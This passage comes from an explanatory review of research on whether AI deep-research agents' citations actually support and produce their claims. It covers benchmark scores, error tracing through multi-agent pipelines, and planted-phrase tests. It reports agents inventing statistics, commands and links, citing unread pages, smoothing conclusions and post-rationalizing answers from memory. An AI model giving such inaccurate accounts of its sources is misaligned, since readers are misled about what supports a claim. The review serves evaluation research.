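For the 11 closed models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of citations were relevant, but only 39 to 77 per cent passed the factual test. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7 per cent of its citations were relevant, yet its factual score was 47.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest factual score, at 76.8 per cent. Someone who opens a few links and skims the headlines will therefore get much too good an impression of a report. The three open-weight models produced a report with valid citations for only 17 to 40 per cent of the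 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, by changing the maximum number of tool calls. The factual scores fell in both cases:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent at every depth. Factual accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points, which the paper reports as "42 per cent".

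Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model that has to combine facts from many pages mixes them up. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. An agent that has read more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The tables also don't show how many citations lie behind each row. GPT-5.4 scored higher in the main comparison, where the closed models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, than it did in this experiment with a limit of 10. The decline appears in both models and is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

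### The right answer with the wrong passage

A link to a 200-page document is not much use to a reader who has to find one figure in it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can point to the exact place. The benchmark supplies the documents, so it tests how well models read long files, not how well they research the web. It has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. The model sees the pages as images and has to answer the question and draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer.

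The team tested which passages were needed to answer a question by hiding each candidate in turn from a strong model. If the model could no longer answer, they marked the hidden passage as crucial. They also discarded questions that a model could answer without any document.

A response earns credit under their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, if

$$A \geq 4 \quad \text{and} \quad (R \geq 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \geq 0.6)$$

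Here $A$ is a judge's score out of 5 for the answer, and $R$ is a judge's score out of 5 for how well the boxed passages support it. $\text{Rec}$ is the share of crucial passages that the model located. A box locates a passage if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. A model can therefore earn credit for a passage the team hadn't marked if the judge finds that it supports the answer well.

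GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone and 59.0 when its evidence was also counted. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest score of the 20 models with evidence counted, 76.0, down from 86.1 for its answers alone. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B, fell from 72.3 to 22.5. The first score is an average of marks out of 5, converted to a scale of 100, and the second is the percentage of responses that passed, so the 28-point gap for GPT-5.4 is not exactly the share of questions it answered correctly with bad evidence.

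Ma and colleagues sorted the models' failures and found that 35 to 52 per cent involved the wrong page or passage, while only 1 to 5 per cent involved an imprecise box around the right evidence. Most of the others were wrong answers.

A later experiment suggests the suspicion was partly right. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) let six open-weight models quote their evidence and used separate software to find each quotation on the page. Between 82 and 97 per cent of the models' correct answers lacked adequate evidence when they had to give coordinates, compared with between 39 and 65 per cent when they could quote. Evidently these models could often identify the relevant passage but not give its coordinates. The failure rate was still high, though, and the experiment did not include GPT-5.4 or the Gemini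 models. Correct coordinates or a correct quotation also do not show that the model took its answer from that passage.

### Why the figures disagree

These studies use similar words for different counts, and the results depend heavily on the size of the unit counted. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that Qwen3-VL-235B found the right page in just under 58 per cent of cases. Ma and colleagues report that the model's recall for the exact passages was 11.3 per cent.

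A claim can have several parts, and a source may support only some of them. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), such a source gets the label "partial", and there are separate labels for full support, contradiction and insufficient material. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also had their judge choose between full, partial and no support, but their matrix contains only 0s and 1s, and they do not explain which value partial support receives.

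It can also be unclear which sentences a citation covers. When a link ends a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. The agent may have cited the page only for the last one, in which case the earlier sentences are marked unsupported because they were checked against a page that wasn't cited for them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of where errors enter a report, has human annotators look at the surrounding sentences and the reference list before deciding which citations belong to a claim.

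Citation scores also depend on how much of the source the judge is given. The judge in *InsightRAG* usually sees only a title, web address or similar details. Onweller and colleagues cut the page to its first 5,000 characters for the relevance test, and mention no such limit for the factual one. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that shortening the source in this way makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher, because the supporting passage may come later in the text. When they graded one set of answers with five automated judges, the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent, mostly because the strict judges rejected sound citations. Two percentages from different papers are therefore not comparable unless both papers used the same judge and procedure.

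Pages that the tester cannot open cause a similar problem. About 15 per cent of the web addresses in the *DeepTRACE* audit led to a paywall or an error, and the team left those sources out of any calculation that needed their text. Onweller and colleagues counted a blocked page as a failed link. If two of the nine sound citations in the invented drug report led to paywalled journals, leaving them out would give a precision of 7/10, or 0.70, while counting them as failures would give 7/12, or 0.58. A reader with a library subscription would still find 0.75.

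The effect can be larger in practice. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited web links work. In one of their tests, 18.2 per cent of GPT-5.1's citations were to Reddit, which blocks many automated visits. About 8.5 per cent of the model's links were dead if all the Reddit links were counted as working, and 26.7 per cent if they were all counted as dead.

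A dead link may once have worked, or the agent may have made it up. To tell which, Rao and colleagues looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed those with no archived copy as invented. Of the links from OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1 per cent were dead, but only 3.5 per cent looked invented. For Google's agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 18.5 and 13.3 per cent. This method can misclassify real pages that the archive never saved. The distinction matters to a reader because only a page that once existed could have supported the claim.

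A page can also change while staying online. When Liu and colleagues revisited the single-document questions in *CiteVQA* a few months after its release, some of the PDFs had disappeared or no longer matched the annotated version. They could verify only 719 of the 987 questions. An audit of a web report may have the same problem if nobody saved the pages.

### What a supported report can leave out

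A report with perfect citation recall and precision can still mislead if its sources are unreliable or if it omits evidence that would change its conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. Checking a report's citations one by one also cannot reveal the evidence it omitted.

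The debate questions in *DeepTRACE* show how easily a report can become one-sided. GPT-5's deep-research mode argued mainly for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it should not be. In the second report it cited, among other things, life-cycle studies that favour bottled water over other packaged drinks and the case of a university where plastic waste rose after a ban. Both reports could be accurate in every sentence, but a reader who saw only one would get a distorted picture.

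Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Both questions ask for one side, and a student preparing for a debate would be happy with either answer. But the measure is also lenient, because a long report counts as balanced if it contains a single opposing sentence. Even so, all six systems in the results above gave one-sided answers more than half the time.

A report can also leave out contrary evidence from a source it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion smoothed if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower. In the paper's example, a report concludes that generating images from discrete tokens looks more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The report cites the paper on Emu3, a model that works with tokens. In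 that paper, people preferred Emu3's pictures to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test. An ordinary check of the citation would find the supporting result and not look for the contrary one.

To detect such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues run two agents over all the documents a report cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, with 3 or more treated as materially misleading. On the largest of their four sets of questions, 27 per cent of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These are recent systems, so better models have not eliminated the problem. The researchers suspect that one cause is citing pages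 without reading them, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. But Luna's conclusions were among the least smoothed, so this can't be the main reason the systems differ.

Their method compares conclusions only with documents that the report cites, so an agent that never opened the opposing studies could do well on it. Suppose five of ten trials of a treatment are favourable and five are unfavourable. The agent finds a favourable trial first, searches for more like it, and stops after reading four favourable trials and one unfavourable one. Its report can describe all five trials it read correctly and still conclude that the treatment probably works.

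Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure this by fixing in advance the pool of $N$ documents that the agent could have read. Each document has a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1 for how strongly it supports one side or the other, and the average

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

gives the direction of the evidence as a whole. In the invented example, with scores of 1 and −1, the pool averages 0 and the five trials the agent read average 0.6.

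In one experiment, two open-weight models received 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies in the pools, and only the order of the search results changed. Putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones shifted the average score of what the agents read by 0.24. A statistical correction, based on predictions for the unread studies and on the probability with which the agent picked each study, reduced the shift to 0.15. This correction needs a complete list of the available documents and a log of those probabilities. A user with only the finished report has neither and would have to search for the opposing studies independently.

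## Where claims and citations go wrong between source and report

In many research systems, the agent that writes the report has never seen the pages it cites. Other agents search and read, then pass it notes with web addresses or reference numbers attached. One of them may have matched a source to a claim several steps earlier, and every agent since then may have reworded the claim. Comparing the claim with the page shows whether they still match, but not at which step a mismatch arose or whether the writer took the claim from its notes at all.

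Language models damage text that they process repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models passed texts along a chain, mostly by translating them, and longer chains distorted the content more. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), 19 models degraded documents by 50 per cent on average over 20 interactions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 degraded them by 25 per cent. A report usually goes through far fewer processing steps, and these experiments did not track citations, so they are weak evidence of how much a research system loses.

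### Testing each agent against its own input

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, directly measures the loss in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. As of May 2026, these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks with a public leaderboard. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters that the orchestrator then edits.

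The ordinary check for citation recall compares a sentence in the report with the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent received, and assume for the moment that this material is sound. An agent does its job if it writes only what its cited input supports, carries the citations forward, and does not use uncited input. This comparison is also more manageable, because a judge reads a few notes instead of hundreds of full pages.

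The judge is GPT-5 mini, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. It first copies, word for word, every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages together don't support the whole sentence, the judge labels it a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the passages with citations are enough on their own. If they aren't, it labels the error as reliance on uncited input.

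Then the judge looks at the sentence's own citations. A sentence with none is an uncited output. If it has some, the judge keeps only those passages $\sigma$ for which

$$C_\sigma \subseteq C_s$$

where $C_\sigma$ is the set of citations on the passage and $C_s$ the set on the sentence. If these passages no longer support the sentence, it has insufficient citations. A sentence gets the label of the first test it fails, so a hallucinated sentence that also lacks a citation counts only as a hallucination.

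### One sentence, followed back

Suppose a report on an invented blood-pressure drug contains the sentence "In patients over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points and halved the number of falls", with a citation to page 4. Page 4 is a trial that found the 9-point drop but did not count falls, so the sentence fails the check for citation recall. The orchestrator's notes include the 9-point drop, with a citation to page 4. The label depends on what else they contain:

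| What the notes contain about falls | Citation on the final sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Page 4 | Hallucination |
| The claim, without a citation | Page 4 | Reliance on uncited input |
| The claim, citing page 7 | None | Uncited output |
| The claim, citing page 7 | Page 4 | Insufficient citations |
| The claim, citing page 4 | Page 4 | No error by the orchestrator |

In the last case, the orchestrator has repeated its notes correctly, so the procedure goes back to the researcher that wrote the note and runs the same tests. Suppose the researcher received an extract from page 4 and a search service's summary of several pages. If neither mentions falls, the researcher invented the claim. If the summary mentions them, the procedure compares the summary with the pages it summarizes. The procedure stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page.

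Working backwards this way tends to put the blame on agents near the end of the chain. If the researcher had invented the claim about falls and the orchestrator had then dropped the citation, the results would include only the orchestrator's mistake.

"Hallucination" here means that the agent's input did not support a sentence, whether or not the sentence is true. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, AI-Q's orchestrator wrote a sentence about what Japanese consumers will pay for safer food. Nothing the orchestrator had received supported two parts of the sentence, yet the cited page did discuss some of those points. The researchers suggest that the model already knew about them. This is what post-rationalization could look like in a research system, although one example cannot show how common it is.

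### Results for three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. All the figures are percentages:

| Measure | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final reports | 58.7 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| Faulty sentences: orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Faulty sentences: reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
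| Faulty sentences: researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Faulty sentences: search summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Faulty extracts from a single page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100 |

Agents made few mistakes when they worked on one page at a time. MS-Agent's search summaries each cover a single page, and almost all were sound. Most of AI-Q's summaries, which cover all the pages a query returned, were faulty. The extracts also did well, but their test was easier. Each extract comes with the address of its page, so its citation can't go missing, and the judge only had to decide whether the page supported it.

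The kind of mistake also differed. Hallucinations made up 79 per cent of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31 per cent of those by its orchestrator, whose other mistakes concerned citations. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a researcher's note but dropped its citation of Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders. The researcher ran on a small open-weight model, Nemotron Nano 30B, and the orchestrator on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b for every role, and hallucinations accounted for 95 per cent of the errors in its reports. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

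MS-Agent's recall is also low because its agents cite one another's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes remained in the final report. Readers can't interpret them, so the team did not count them as citations, though the claims they were attached to may have had good sources.

### How an agent can be fairly reliable and cause most of the errors

AI-Q's orchestrator got 30.9 per cent of its sampled sentences wrong, the lowest rate, apart from the planner's, of any agent that writes prose for the report. Yet 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports were traced to it. The first percentage is a share of the orchestrator's sampled sentences, while the second is a share of all errors in the final reports.

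Of every 100 claims in AI-Q's reports that need a citation, about 41 lack adequate support, since recall is 58.7 per cent. If the orchestrator caused 84.7 per cent of these, it caused about 35, close to the roughly 31 expected from its own error rate. The same calculation gives 93 for TrajectoryKit, close to its sampled rate of 92.5 per cent, but 38 for MS-Agent, whose sampled rate is only 16.8 per cent, so MS-Agent's figures are harder to reconcile.

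The researchers in AI-Q caused only about six of the 41 bad claims, even though more than two thirds of their sentences were faulty. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the whole report, so all its mistakes reach the reader, whereas a faulty note does no harm if it is left out. The rule for assigning blame also leaves some of the researchers' mistakes uncounted because later ones get the blame. The 84.7 per cent therefore does not mean that the notes are in good shape.

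Some errors do pass through every stage into the report. A search service summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and added that the office would feed its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages contained this claim. A researcher repeated it and cited the URLs the service had supplied, and the orchestrator wrote that there were "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases". The researcher and the orchestrator both passed their tests because each had repeated its input correctly, but the reader got a claim with links to real articles that do not support it.

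Rewording can also hide an error. One of AI-Q's researcher agents invented a set of commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's Kubernetes Engine and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator left out the commands and wrote only that the service could schedule limits on capacity. Anyone who tried the commands would soon have found that they did not exist, but the error is harder to notice in the general statement.

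A chain can deliver a false claim even if no agent makes a mistake of this kind. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes how agents that come across credible but misleading material can condense it into intermediate notes and reuse it in the final report without verifying it. If every agent copies the false claim correctly and keeps the citation, the trace shows no error and the claim counts towards citation recall.

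### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited, because extracts had proved the most reliable material in the system. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. This sentence came directly after an existing instruction to fall back on a best-effort analysis when searches return too little. That earlier instruction may have encouraged the orchestrator to write without sources.

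| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction about citations | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how far a result might move with another sample of questions. A 5-point gain in recall is weak evidence when each result has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, though Hirsch and colleagues call the gains substantial. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5 to 6 points, about as large as the gain. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the published averages don't allow one. The unchanged system also scored 58.7 per cent on the earlier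 20 questions and 64.5 per cent on all 50, a bigger shift in recall than either repair produced. The 6.5-point rise in precision with extracts is somewhat better evidence.

After the new instruction, uncited outputs did fall as the researchers expected, from 48 to 13 per cent in the breakdown of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors overall fell much less, from 70 to 60 per cent, which suggests that other citation errors partly replaced them. An orchestrator can follow an instruction to cite by adding a link that supports only part of its sentence.

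Both repairs left the reports' quality scores almost unchanged. This should reassure developers who worry that stricter citation will make reports worse, but it also means that the scores barely reflect citation quality.

### Good scores for badly supported reports

The quality score in these experiments is RACE, from *DeepResearch Bench*. An LLM judge marks a report for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the user's instructions, with weights that depend on the task. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the final score as

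$$\text{RACE} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $S$ is the weighted total for the report or for a reference report on the same question. In the benchmark's recommended set-up, which *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent wrote the references. A report as good as the reference scores 50, so AI-Q's 52.6 is slightly better.

None of the four marks measures whether the report agrees with the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues report that TrajectoryKit, despite a citation recall of 7.1 per cent, had a score competitive with MS-Agent's. A judge that doesn't open the source can mistake a made-up statistic for depth, and so might a person skimming the report.

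Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared two research systems on 100 tasks. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, added content with little basis in its sources in 25 of its reports, and Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, did so in 80. Their RACE scores were much closer, at 53.6 and 48.0. The better-supported system scored higher, so quality and support are somewhat related, but a reader could not infer a difference of 25 to 80 reports from the scores.

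*DeepResearch Bench* has a separate citation test called FACT, which counts a report's supported citations and calculates citation precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations was accurate. FACT covers only statements that already have a link, so it leaves out claims with no citation. A system could do well on both RACE and FACT and still leave many claims without a source.

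*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that a low count of supported citations does not prove that a report is bad. A report with eight citations can have at most eight supported ones, and a system can raise its count by citing duplicates. This may excuse a low count in a concise report whose few citations are sound, but it does little to excuse TrajectoryKit's results, because recall is a share of claims rather than a count, and most of TrajectoryKit's failures were inventions.

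### When later steps inherit an early error

An unsupported claim can also affect what an agent does next. An agent that decides too early who a question is about will search for more about that person and may never consider anyone else. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs on questions with short answers and had experts mark the steps where an agent made, reused or settled on a claim without adequate support. They found such errors in 67.7 per cent of all runs and in 36.9 per cent of the runs that ended with the right answer, so an account of the search can contain a mistake even when the answer is correct.

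Retrieval was one of the less error-prone stages relative to how often each stage occurred. Agents made far more errors when choosing between candidates or writing the final answer, which fits the finding that AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in its reports. In failed runs, the first error often came either very early or very late.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for early errors in commercial products. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks, half open-ended and half with short answers. Half of the short-answer tasks have no correct answer, because the team changed a detail such as a date in an answerable question until no answer fit. To choose the answerable tasks, they ran two open-source agents on a larger pool and kept the tasks that produced the most errors. The results therefore show how agents fail on hard cases,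 not how often they fail in normal use. An earlier version of the paper used Gemini Deep Research, one of the systems under test, to choose the tasks.

The researchers tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce. For each run, they sorted the text the product displayed on screen into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, then split it into individual claims and planned actions. They checked claims in the final report against the cited pages, and claims made along the way against everything the agent had retrieved. If the cited page did not support a claim but another retrieved page did, they recorded a misattribution; if no retrieved page supported it, they recorded a fabrication. A claim made along the way could still pass if it followed from earlier supported claims.

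The study also examined what the plans were based on, and counted an action as propagation if it made sense by itself but relied on an earlier fabricated claim. A check of the final report can miss this error because the false claim may no longer appear there, even though it determined where the agent searched.

Another measure concerns evidence that an agent retrieved and then ignored. The researchers sort the retrieved passages into groups by topic, rank the groups by relevance to the question, and give each ignored group $c$ a penalty:

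$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

Here $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $R_c$ is its rank, and $N_c$ is the number of less relevant groups that the agent used. An agent that ignores a three-passage group ranked second but uses ten groups ranked below it gets a penalty of 3 × 10 / 2 = 15. If the ignored group had ranked fifteenth, the penalty would have been 3 × 10 / 15 = 2.

All the agents ignored much of what they found, especially what they found late in a run. Even among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 83.6 per cent of the small ones and 74.4 per cent of the large ones. A finding that appears on only one page is therefore more likely to be left out than an equally relevant one that many pages repeat.

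Zhan and colleagues traced how errors spread by linking an early error to a later one if the later claim followed logically from it or the later action relied on it. They could do this for only three agents because the others did not show enough of their work. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. For Salesforce's open-source agent, more than 40 per cent of the errors occurred in the last third.

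These links are weaker evidence of cause than they may appear. A model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it at two points in a run, and the method would link the two even if the second did not depend on the first. To find out whether it did, someone would have to remove the first claim and rerun the later steps. Zhan and colleagues describe the links as potential dependencies and found that planned actions relied on earlier fabrications relatively rarely.

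Two research teams disagree about how much a better model would help. One replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent on 20 tasks. The share of error propagation in the late stage hardly moved, from 43.4 to 42.7 per cent, and the agent still favoured early and repeated evidence, so the team concluded that the workflow design is responsible. The other team, Hirsch and colleagues, think that the model's capability matters more than how the agents are arranged, because the system with the smallest model invented the most. Both could be right, since the first comparison concerns when errors occur and which evidence gets used, and the second concerns the kind of error. But the Salesforce test covers one system and few tasks, and Hirsch and colleagues compared systems that differ in more than their models. They note that separating the two explanations would take a system that runs the same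 model in every role.

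## Whether the cited documents produced the answer

Comparing a report with its sources cannot show whether the agent would have written the same sentences without them. To find out what produced an answer, researchers have to change the documents and check whether the answer changes, or look inside the model. They have mostly done this with small models and short questions, so there is less evidence about what causes agents' answers than about whether sources support those answers.

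### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the model's claim, and the document had a causal effect on that claim. The second condition is ordinary source support, and only the third concerns how the answer came about.

Some documents help produce an answer but fail the second condition, like the passage that gave Linda Lingle's name but not her party. So every citation in a report could be faithful even if the report leaves out some of the documents that led to its answer.

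Causal effect is hard to test directly, so Wallat and colleagues derive two simpler requirements from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from parametric memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They tested only the second requirement. When a model repeats its answer after a document has changed, an outside observer can't tell whether it switched to another source or never used the first one.

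### Citations added after the writing

Some systems write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. The model may answer entirely from what it learned in training, or it may read some documents, write without citations, and leave a separate search to add them afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call the citations in both cases unfaithful by design. The system chooses a source by comparing it with the finished sentence, so it would choose the same source however the model had arrived at that sentence.

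Developers may still prefer to add citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during generation with citing afterwards on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for almost every method. The most direct comparison is between two versions of ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. In the table, correctness combines citation precision and recall, measured against each dataset's list of correct sources. Coverage is the share of those sources that appear in the response. All figures are percentages.

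| Dataset | Correctness, cited while writing | Correctness, cited afterwards | Coverage, cited while writing | Coverage, cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Adding citations after writing the answer, rather than during writing, raised coverage on all four datasets but lowered correctness on three. The differences were larger with more elaborate methods. On FEVER, one method that cites during writing reached 94 per cent correctness but covered only 27 per cent of the listed sources. Two library specialists rated samples of the output. They found every claim properly supported in 78 per cent of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69 per cent of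 those with citations added during writing.

The paper's tables may be unreliable. The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet the two scores often differ widely. A version with no retrieval got the best correctness score on ALCE, 88 per cent, which is hard to believe when the methods with retrieval scored between 21 and 42 per cent.

For high-stakes applications such as health care and law, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated. These are the fields where Wallat and colleagues most want assurance that the model used its sources. The two positions conflict because Saxena and colleagues measured whether citations were correct and complete, not whether the sources had influenced the text. A hospital that followed their advice might get better-supported answers, but its staff could not assume that the answers came from the cited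 sources.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues also tested whether a model that cites as it writes does any better. They used Command-R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question, the model received five passages from Wikipedia. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of the passages. The researchers then inserted "Carl Weathers" into an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added the article to the passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon article along with the other two.

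They repeated this with three kinds of document, and counted only the trials in which the original phrase appeared again in the new answer:

| Document that received the phrase | Trials counted | Document cited for the phrase | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 116 | 12 |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 | 57 |
| Already cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55 |

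Command-R+ evidently cited many documents because they contained the right words. This is only indirect evidence that it post-rationalizes answers from memory. The model may have got the fact that Weathers played Creed from one of the original passages, then cited every document that mentioned his name. In that case, its answer would have come from a retrieved document, and only the citation of the Nixon article would be clearly unfaithful.

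The researchers also checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answers. Given only the altered document, the model produced the original phrase in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with at least 30 per cent when given documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain enough to answer the question. But the figure for the original sources is also low, which suggests either that the model's answers are unstable or that some of its first citations were already unfaithful.

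The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57 per cent is a share of documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not of the model's ordinary citations, and it comes from the condition where the alteration worked best. It also excludes 226 trials in which the phrase did not reappear. Counting those as trials in which the document attracted no citation for the phrase lowers the share to 273 out of 702, or 39 per cent.

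The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model might recall that Berlin is the capital of Germany, look for a passage that says so, and ignore an unrelated document with "Berlin" planted in it. It would pass the test even though its answer came from memory. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be above or below 57 per cent.

### The same test with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and adds a control, in which the model sees the same documents without the planted phrase. The researchers subtract one rate from the other:

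$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. The test has to count only citations attached to the sentence in question, as Wallat and colleagues also tried to do. Counting citations anywhere in the new answer would make Qwen look very careless, because it cited 79 to 90 per cent of these documents after planting. But the rate without planting was 100 per cent, because the researchers had selected documents that the model already cited.

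In the main condition, the researchers added the phrase to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. For example, when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

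They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training was reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward a model for good results, here for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model cited the planted passage:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
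| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding the agents for correct answers did not noticeably improve their citations. The experiment would usually have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

These rates are much lower than 57 per cent, but this doesn't show that models have improved. Qwen2.5-7B is itself a 2024 model. The instructions in the repeat also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could be cited only in place of the original source, whereas Command-R+ could cite both. The paper summarises its results on Wikipedia questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but that figure, like the earlier 57 per cent, is a rate for altered passages.

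The researchers switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but left out much of what a research agent does. An agent that would answer "Republican" without searching could search for "Linda Lingle Republican" and cite the page it finds. The page would be genuine and support the claim, and planting a phrase in another document would not reveal that the agent had its answer before it searched.

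### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can examine the decision to cite more directly. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Heuss also worked on the Command-R+ experiment. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for starting a citation instead of ending the sentence:

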